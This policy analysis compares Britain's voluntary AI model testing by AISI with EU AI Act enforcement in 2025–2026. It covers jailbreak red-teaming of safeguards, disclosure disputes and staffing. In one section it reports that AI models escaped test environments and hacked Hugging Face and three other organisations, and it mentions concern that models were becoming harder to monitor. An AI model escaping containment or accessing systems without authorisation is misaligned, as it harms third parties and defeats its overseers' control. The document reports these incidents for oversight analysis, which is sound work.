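On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering the models released that week.

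Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official anonymously confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Given sources in both governments, the White House very likely made the request. How each company responded is less certain. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, while OpenAI declined to comment.

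The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. The official said the United States should come first "because they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with the July statement that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies, although a request technically leaves the decision with them.

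The security argument has some force for a model that can find unknown flaws in software. American agencies would want to repair their own systems before anyone else learned of the flaws, and even a trusted ally's testers might leak what they found. The argument is much weaker for Opus 5.5. Criminals could use it as soon as it went on public sale, so keeping it from AISI only denied the British government the chance to prepare.

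### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, allowing developers to share unreleased models with AISI again. Reuters, in a story on the Telegraph report carried by the Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), said that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. The public evidence is therefore weaker for the reversal than for the request, though AISI's later work is consistent with a reversal.

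The usual figure of 17 days is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, since neither government has published when the restriction began or ended. Anthropic had already left AISI out on 1 September, so for that company the gap was at least 40 days.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's explanation that Narayan lobbied Washington behind the scenes. He may well have done, but the account flatters the British government, and nobody in Washington has confirmed it. Downing Street had also lobbied hard in June, with a prime minister involved, and got no exemption.

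American policy was also changing for other reasons. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. An administration that was starting to demand more from developers had less reason to stop an ally from testing their models. The restriction may also have ended because American agencies had finished reviewing the September models. If so, Britain could face the same wait at the next launch. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right.

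### What AISI missed and what it tested afterwards

Only one model released that month is known to have reached its first users without AISI having tested it. The evidence on the others is incomplete.

| Model | Release (2026) | Tested by AISI before launch? | Tested later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations only | No | Not confirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
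| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in launch week; exact timing not public | Yes, results published in December |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear; OpenAI did not say whether it followed the request | Not confirmed |

Testing after launch would have come too late to influence the launch, but it would still have been useful. AISI could have told British banks and hospitals what the models could do, or found ways round the models' safeguards for the developers to block.

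AISI and Anthropic were publicly cooperating again by 23 October, when they published parallel reports on the summer incident with Mythos 5. Those reports concerned an older model, so they provide little evidence about access to new ones. AISI's 1 December report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra provides better evidence. Both models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

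AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. So less than two months after the reported reversal, it had privileged access to the newest model from at least one of the two companies. The results came out after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so they do not show whether AISI received the model before the public did.

### Would a British law have secured the models?

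Suppose Parliament had passed the bill Labour ministers were preparing in late 2024, and that the bill had required developers to submit large language models to AISI before selling them in Britain.

Such a law might not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic supplied it only to American organisations. But Fable 5.1, which was on general sale, was the same underlying model. If the law had applied to the underlying model and let AISI demand a version without safeguards, AISI would have been entitled to examine nearly everything that Mythos 5.1 could do. Under a law that covered only the finished product, the safeguards would have stopped AISI from getting answers to its most important questions.

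The law would have mattered more on 22 September, because Washington had made a request, which American companies can lawfully refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI could have replied that British law left them no choice, though they might still have granted the request to please the White House. Three months earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to disable its best models for 18 days. The company was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain.

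A cautious company would probably have delayed its British launch until the American review was over and then submitted the model to AISI. British customers would have waited, perhaps for weeks, but they would not have been using a model that their government had been unable to test. A few weeks' delay would be justified for an AI system dangerous enough to break into well-defended networks, but not for a modest update to a chatbot, which a sensible law would exempt.

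The harder case would arise if Washington responded to the British law with an order like June's. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called that directive an escalation in the American use of export controls. A developer subject to both laws would break American law if it gave AISI the model and British law if it sold the model in Britain untested, so it could obey both only by staying out of the British market. Parliament could prevent the conflict by exempting any developer that a foreign government had forbidden to share its model, but then Washington could cancel the British requirement at any time by issuing an order.

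Even with that exception, the law would have had some value, because American officials would have had to issue a formal order to stop a test, and a company can publish such an order or challenge it in court. Anthropic disclosed the June directive on the day it arrived. The September request became public only through a leak, more than three weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

A British statute could therefore have kept untested models off the British market and made it harder for Washington to interfere quietly, but it could not have made Washington release a model. Supporters of the voluntary system can argue that a private understanding was easier for the Americans to restore because they did not have to give way to a foreign law. That is plausible, but Washington's conduct in June suggests that it can ignore a friendly request from London as easily as it might resent a legal demand.

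### What the AI Act secured in the same weeks

The EU was no better protected than Britain in June. According to Chatham House, the export controls took away the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered the EU days earlier. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August.

They had been in force for a month when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. ENISA was testing the older Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, apparently by agreement. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the AI Office or ENISA received Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna before launch. The reported American request concerned AISI, but the official spoke of securing American systems before sharing with "partners", which suggests that Europeans would have had to wait as well.

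The Act did give the AI Office an advantage after launch. The Office could use its new powers on any September model that met the systemic-risk test and was sold in the EU, while AISI could only ask the companies to cooperate. The companies also owed the Office a model report under the Code of Practice. But the Code allowed an extension of 15 business days, so the full report on a model launched on 22 September could have arrived as late as 13 October, two days after the Telegraph reported that British access had resumed.

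Britain would have shared in that protection if it had stayed in the EU, though AISI would still have needed Washington to let it test American models early. An American export order could also block the AI Office, because its officials are also foreign nationals. But a developer that couldn't satisfy both Washington and Brussels would risk losing the whole EU market, so American companies would have a stronger reason to lobby their government for an exception.

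## Whether testing or law changed what developers did

A developer that learns of a flaw in its model may fix it because it wants a safe product, in which case a government only has to supply the information. Leverage, the ability to make a developer do something on safety that it otherwise would not, matters when the fix is expensive or the developer would rather not disclose the flaw. AISI has a good record of finding flaws that developers were willing to fix. There is much less evidence that AISI or the AI Act has made a developer act against its wishes.

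### Flaws that developers fixed

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers an exercise that began that May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week.

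AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of its products, corrected how it enforced some policies, and retrained some classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content. It also fixed settings that had let malicious material pass in or out without triggering moderation.

OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some of the guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off its system for banning accounts. Criminals have none of these advantages, and OpenAI says that some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. The number of reports therefore overstates the danger that the public escaped. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to beat the whole system, and its attempts triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would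 probably have banned a real attacker.

Anthropic made a deeper change. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, which must have taken more work than blocking a single method.

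Anthropic doesn't specify which institute found that jailbreak. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, attributes the improvements at both companies to CAISI's research in partnership with AISI. Working alone, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, the quickest fix in either account.

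All four organisations benefit from saying their cooperation succeeded, and outsiders cannot check the vulnerability reports. But the companies describe changes to specific products, which is stronger evidence than general praise. Their accounts support the UK government's claim that AISI has helped "fix vulnerabilities in AI systems before they are widely used", at least for these products.

AISI also has some evidence that safeguards improved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. AISI deserves only part of the credit for such gains. OpenAI's safeguards, for example, also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three separate campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report flaws.

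### Findings that did not stop a release

In the same report, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, including Claude and Gemini. Davies, an AISI scientist, told the newspaper that developers "try to fix it, report something back to us". Developers still sell models whose safeguards an expert team can defeat.

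In an early example, Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 after learning that AISI could routinely get round the version of the safeguards it tested. The release was defensible because Anthropic had judged that the model's abilities did not yet call for its stronger protections. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that government testers had recently produced another effective universal jailbreak, which the company was still using to improve its safeguards.

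These cases show that developers released or sold models despite known weaknesses, but not that any developer rejected a specific recommendation from AISI. AISI rarely publishes its recommendations, so a refusal could easily stay private.

Neither AISI nor any developer has publicly described a company delaying or cancelling a release because of an AISI finding. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but it presented this as its own decision. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. This is the clearest case of a government forcing a frontier model off the market over a reported flaw.

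### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

A developer has less reason to cooperate when it has to publish embarrassing information or delay a launch for an outside test. The best-documented British dispute of this kind was over Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

Google signed voluntary commitments on frontier AI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It promised to be publicly transparent about its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. It also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models. Companies also agreed to share more detailed information with their home governments. Fortune took Google's home government to be that of the United States, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

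Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. A spokesperson said the model had been tested before release, but Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether it had submitted the model to British or American government evaluators.

The model card appeared on 16 April, a week after Fortune's article. By then Google was offering a "preview" version. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, calls it essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers", but neither that addition nor Google's further technical reports up to June named them.

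On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It had 60 signatories from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. TIME reported that the signatories said releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, described the signatories as accusing the company of violating its safety pledges.

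In its background paper, PauseAI argued that Google had broken the spirit of its promise on assessing risks, because its first safety report came almost a month after the release and left out external testing. PauseAI also argued that Google had explicitly broken its promise to explain the role of governments, because the company had not answered reporters who asked directly.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release. Both statements can be true, since AISI could have tested the model in the summer.

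PauseAI's second charge was stronger. Google had promised to explain whether governments took part, but it gave no clear public answer about AISI for about five months. The complaint about the late card is less certain, because the quoted promise of transparency set no deadline. The exception for sensitive information might also have covered some technical details, but hardly the fact that AISI had received the model.

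Publicity seems to have had some effect, since Google published its model card a week after Fortune's article and revised it 12 days later. British institutions had little effect, because AISI could not demand the model in March and 60 parliamentarians could only write a letter.

The Code of Practice did not yet exist, but it would have given the AI Office a clearer right to information. Google published its card 16 business days after the release, and the Code allows at most 15 even for a delayed model report. But that report goes to the AI Office, and signatories must publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the British public might have waited just as long.

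### What changed after the EU duties began

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code when the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

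Most of the American companies had to change relatively little to sign the Code, because they already had safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024. Meta published a framework in February 2025, five months before it rejected the Code. These frameworks are therefore poor evidence that the Act influenced developers, though some may have been written with future regulation in mind.

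Changes in a single company's behaviour are more informative. The best period to examine is August to December 2025, when the EU duties had begun but the first similar American state law had not yet taken effect.

| Developer | Before August 2025 | August to December 2025 | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Released Grok 4 in July without a safety report | Published a Grok 4 model card and a revised safety framework in August, and a card with Grok 4.1 in November | Criticism from researchers at rival companies; an overdue promise from Seoul |
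| Google | Published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 22 days after release | Published a model card and a separate report on severe risks in the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro | The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | Published safety reports with most major models, but not with GPT-4.1 | Published one with GPT-5 | Existing practice |
| Anthropic | Published safety reports with its major models | Continued to do so | Existing practice |

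xAI's behaviour fits best with an effect of the EU's rules. It had the weakest record of the four and improved most, within weeks of signing the safety chapter. But it was also late with a framework it had promised at Seoul, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the Grok 4 launch in July. The AI Act also gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into line, so xAI had no urgent legal need to publish a card for Grok 4.

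In September 2025 Google also added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks in its framework, two months after the Code made large-scale manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must assess. Google's researchers had studied manipulation for years, so the Code may only have hastened the change. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the categories in its public framework in April 2025, but it then signed the Code, which required it to assess manipulation. It may do so in non-public documents it sends to the AI Office.

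Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training data. This duty is a cleaner test of legal pressure, because developers had commercial and legal reasons not to reveal where their data came from, and few had promised to do so voluntarily. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that disclosures were still vague in January 2026. In August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had provided only cursory information or none. The duty was binding, but nobody could yet enforce it, and it had achieved little in its first year. This weakens the idea that the companies' better safety reports came mainly from respect for EU law, though training data was a more sensitive commercial matter.

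### The American state laws

From 1 January 2026 the EU's influence is harder to isolate, because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, took effect that day. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency, usually within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

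The Californian duties overlap heavily with the Code's, but California requires developers to publish most of the information, while under the Code they send the main documents to the AI Office. California's law is therefore often the more likely cause if a developer starts publishing fuller safety reports in 2026, and the EU's rules are the obvious cause if it sends a confidential report to Brussels.

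New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers could have changed their practices in anticipation of either law, so even changes made in late 2025 may not be due to the EU's rules alone. Britain benefits from public reports whichever government requires them.

The American laws also complicate Britain's case for testing by agreement. A developer that includes an outside evaluator's results in its Californian report may value AISI more for that reason. Some of the cooperation that British ministers call voluntary could therefore be partly due to those laws.

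### The AI Office's first four months with enforcement powers

In the first year of the duties, the European Commission relied on "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions about how developers assess and reduce risks. It planned to continue them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where the dialogues fell short. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, called the Office's approach in that year "very cooperative". The Office also prepared for stricter enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and that the Commission had launched a tool for whistleblowers.

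In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies. According to an earlier report by Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This is one of the few known cases of a frontier developer using the Act's reporting system.

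On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

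Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. She did not name the companies. She said some developers of the most advanced models received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published their training-data summaries or had ignored informal requests.

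The Commission then became blunter in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier telling reporters on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and reports him adding that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Virkkunen was urging companies to release new models only after successful safety tests. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so she had to urge them.

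Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called these requests the first test of how far the rules reach. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent them after judging that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. AISI could also tell a developer that its documents were inadequate, but the developer could choose to do nothing more.

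In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. There was still no publicly known evaluation of a model under the Act, and no fine, restriction or recall. The AI Office had publicly used only the first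 of the three powers described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the request for information.

Both companies answered the requests. The Act allows fines for refusing a request or giving misleading information, even if the developer's model meets every safety duty. Google faced no such penalty when it left Fortune's questions unanswered in 2025, and it would have faced none if AISI had asked them. The requests are good evidence that the Act can make companies explain themselves. The answers are not public, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the companies changed anything as a result.

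Anthropic's response to its own incidents shows how hard it is to tell why a developer changed its practices. About a month after disclosing the incidents, Anthropic announced changes to its alignment and security work and said that METR would review the incidents independently. The Commission had been in talks with Anthropic since July. But Anthropic's models had just hacked three organisations, so it also had to reassure customers and possible plaintiffs, and it would probably have changed its practices without any regulator.

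The legal basis for a penalty is uncertain too. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The duty to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use gives this reading some support. If the reading is wrong, the Act would have little effect on pre-release testing, which is one of the most dangerous stages of a model's development.

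The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to become able to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. AISI has more experience with such checks.

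### Which conduct moved

| Conduct | British testing | EU law and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing safeguards | Documented repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic, partly shared with CAISI | No public case |
| Giving officials confidential information | Prototypes, models without guardrails and internal guidance, given voluntarily | Incident notices and replies to formal requests |
| Publishing safety reports promptly | No clear effect; Google's 2025 report came late | Possible effect at xAI and Google in late 2025 |
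| Disclosing training data | Outside AISI's work | Little effect in the first year |
| Delaying or cancelling a release on safety grounds | No public case | No public case |
| Accepting a risk limit set by a public authority | None | None; signatories write their own limits |

AISI has influenced how developers build safeguards, where they want the same result as AISI and lack only the knowledge to achieve it. The EU has had more influence on the information developers must give the authorities. A single body could both test and regulate, since test findings help a regulator decide what to ask developers.

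Neither AISI's testing nor the AI Office's enforcement has visibly changed a decision to release a model, where commercial pressure is strongest. AISI has been testing models for just over three years, but the AI Office has had only four months of enforcement, too short a time to tell whether it will use its stronger powers. Private warnings could also have changed a launch without outsiders knowing. A formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would test whether the Commission can make a frontier developer accept a costly change it hasn't already chosen to make.

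## Whether Britain could have had both a law and a strong institute

AISI has more money and more technical staff for testing frontier models than the AI Office, although only the AI Office has a law to enforce. Supporters of the divergence can read this as a sign that Britain built a strong institute because it had no law. That is right only if a British law would have deprived AISI of its funding, its recruits or the developers' cooperation.

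### Money and staff

The taskforce that became AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's starting budget of €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By December 2026 AISI was receiving about £80 million a year, according to the head of MI6. That October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, a sum that may cover several years.

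Testers need money partly because thorough tests use a lot of computing power. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), later reported in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

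The AI Office employs more than 140 people, but many of them promote AI research or support national authorities. More than 40 work in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower number for the evaluation unit. Even if all 38 people the Commission was adding that summer were technical specialists, the Office would still have fewer of them than AISI. Lawfare reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

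| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £80 million a year; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | €46.5 million at the start |
| Total staff | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 140 (mid-2026), before 38 additions |
| Specialists in frontier models | More than 100 technical staff | About 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical |
| Pay | Above usual civil service rates, below industry | Fixed EU scales; 2025 posts offered $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax |
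| Recruitment | Can hire some experts for a fixed term without open competition | Takes several months |
| Nationality | Nearly all, for many technical jobs | EU citizens only |
| Security clearance | British vetting | Vetting by each official's own country |
| Published evaluations | Reports on individual models and on wider trends | None known |
| Legal powers | None | Can demand information and access, order a recall and impose fines |

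Security clearance gives AISI an advantage that the EU would find hard to copy. The EU leaves national security to its member states, so the AI Office has no intelligence service. AISI's interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But Britain would still have had GCHQ inside the EU, and an AI law would not have stopped GCHQ officials from moving to AISI. Clearance also limits the benefit of hiring foreigners, because higher levels of British clearance normally require several years' residence.

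### How AISI hired from the developers

Several leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. AISI says its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with this experience know how developers train models and where the weaknesses may be.

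AISI could not match the pay in industry, where leading engineers can easily make more than a million dollars a year. In 2025 it advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000, including an allowance on top of the civil service salary. Candidates also had to be willing to wait. An AI company normally takes about a week to take someone from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), while a government department usually takes much longer.

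British law normally requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The minister Gould told Parliament in *Civil Servants* (2025) that departments can bring in specialists for up to two years for urgent work.

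In 2024 AISI went to the Civil Service Commission, and the two piloted "class approvals". The Commission set conditions for a type of job and for how AISI assessed candidates, including several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then fill a small number of those jobs without a full competition. The Commission monitored the results, expanded the pilot and allowed the department more exceptions. It has since offered the method to other organisations.

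AISI used exceptions for senior posts as well as junior ones. A list from the Civil Service Commission (2025) includes AISI's heads of testing and alignment. Asked about such appointments since July 2024, DSIT said in its *Response* that many of its recent ones were technical staff for AISI.

The 2010 Act covers the civil service in general, so AISI could have used these exceptions even if Parliament had given it powers over developers. The drawback is that an institute that depends on temporary appointments can lose expertise almost as fast as it gained it. In April 2025, for example, the Commission approved the head of testing for 24 months, so AISI would have to extend the appointment, make it permanent or find someone else by about spring 2027.

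A better argument that the missing law helped AISI is that enforcement duties could have put off some recruits or taken up researchers' time. Someone who wants to study how models deceive people may not want to spend months preparing evidence for a fine. These duties would not necessarily have put off everyone, though. According to Transformer, Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI to join the AI Office's safety unit, although at least two people moved from the Office to AISI in 2025.

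### Why the AI Office had to look outside

In May 2024 the Commission expected the AI Office to have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 and still lacked a head of safety and a lead scientific adviser. Some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting for the Office to process their applications, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. Political pressure to balance staff among the EU's 27 nationalities slowed hiring further.

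These problems come from how the EU staffs its institutions, not from the AI Act. A British regulator would have recruited under British rules. Even if Britain had stayed in the EU, AISI would have been a national body with no duty to hire only EU citizens.

The AI Office makes up for part of its shortage with contracts. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside work on AI safety, in six parts. Four covered the main risks in the Code of Practice, one covered wider social risks, and one was for software to test AI agents. For a given risk, contractors work out how a model could contribute to harm, build tests for that risk and help the Office monitor developments. The Office can use these tests to evaluate models under the Act.

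The Commission can also call on the scientific panel of up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel advises on test methods and on which models pose systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint its members to evaluate a model. Members do this work alongside other jobs, so the panel cannot replace permanent staff.

Contractors can earn more than EU pay scales allow. But few organisations can test frontier models, and some of those also work for developers, which creates conflicts of interest. The AI Office still needs enough experts of its own to specify useful tests and recognise poor ones. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism within the EU that October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

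### France and the United States

France is subject to the AI Act and has an evaluation institute, INESIA. But INESIA is weak evidence on whether a country under the Act could have an institute as strong as AISI, because the French government chose a much lighter design. INESIA coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal status. It also started more than a year after AISI. These choices, which the Act did not require, could easily explain its smaller public role.

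The American arrangement is closer to what Britain might have had. CAISI tests models by agreement with developers, while California enforces its own binding law on frontier developers' safety frameworks and incident reports. That law took effect in January 2026, and xAI reportedly signed a testing agreement with CAISI four months later. The law evidently did not stop xAI from accepting voluntary testing.

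The June 2026 export controls were a harsher test, because they came from the Department of Commerce, which CAISI is part of. Anthropic suffered roughly what a developer fears when it shares a model with the government: officials knew of a flaw, and that led to an order that took the product off the market. Anthropic continued to work with American officials on later releases, but it had little choice, because a company cannot easily avoid its home government. Britain has less power over an American developer.

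### Whether developers drew back after a law applied

If legal duties made developers more guarded, some should have reduced their voluntary cooperation after the EU duties began in August 2025. No developer is publicly known to have done so for that reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all continued to work with AISI afterwards. Anthropic did leave AISI out when it launched Mythos 5.1, but the evidence suggests that Washington was the cause.

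ENISA was also testing recent models by September 2026, after the Commission's power to fine developers took effect. But neither ENISA nor AISI can impose those fines, so developers could still regard both as harmless. The evidence shows that developers will cooperate with a tester while another authority enforces a law against them. Its main weakness is that it does not show how they would treat a tester that could punish them itself.

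The nearest example is the EU's AI Office, which sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were inadequate. Supporters of the voluntary system might see this as the guardedness they predicted, but the companies may have shared as little as they could throughout. Nobody outside knows whether the companies told the Office more before it gained its powers.

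### Separating the tester from the regulator

The strongest reason to keep AISI free of legal powers is that its tests depend on help from developers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI supplied models with fewer guardrails. OpenAI's engineers might have been more careful about what they handed over if the testers had been collecting evidence for a penalty. A developer's lawyers would probably have wanted to check each reply, and slow written correspondence could have replaced a weekly technical meeting.

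This is a reason not to make AISI the enforcer, but Parliament could give enforcement powers to another body, as MPs have since proposed. Britain already separates the two roles in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. Investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, but they cannot fine anyone and do not assign blame. A law could similarly entitle AISI to receive a model without letting it punish the developer.

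In other fields, the same body both tests products and enforces the law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has laboratories that test batches of vaccines, and it can also act against the manufacturers. Drug companies cooperate because they cannot sell a vaccine in Britain without the agency's approval. A frontier developer with customers worldwide might be more willing than a drug company to leave the British market.

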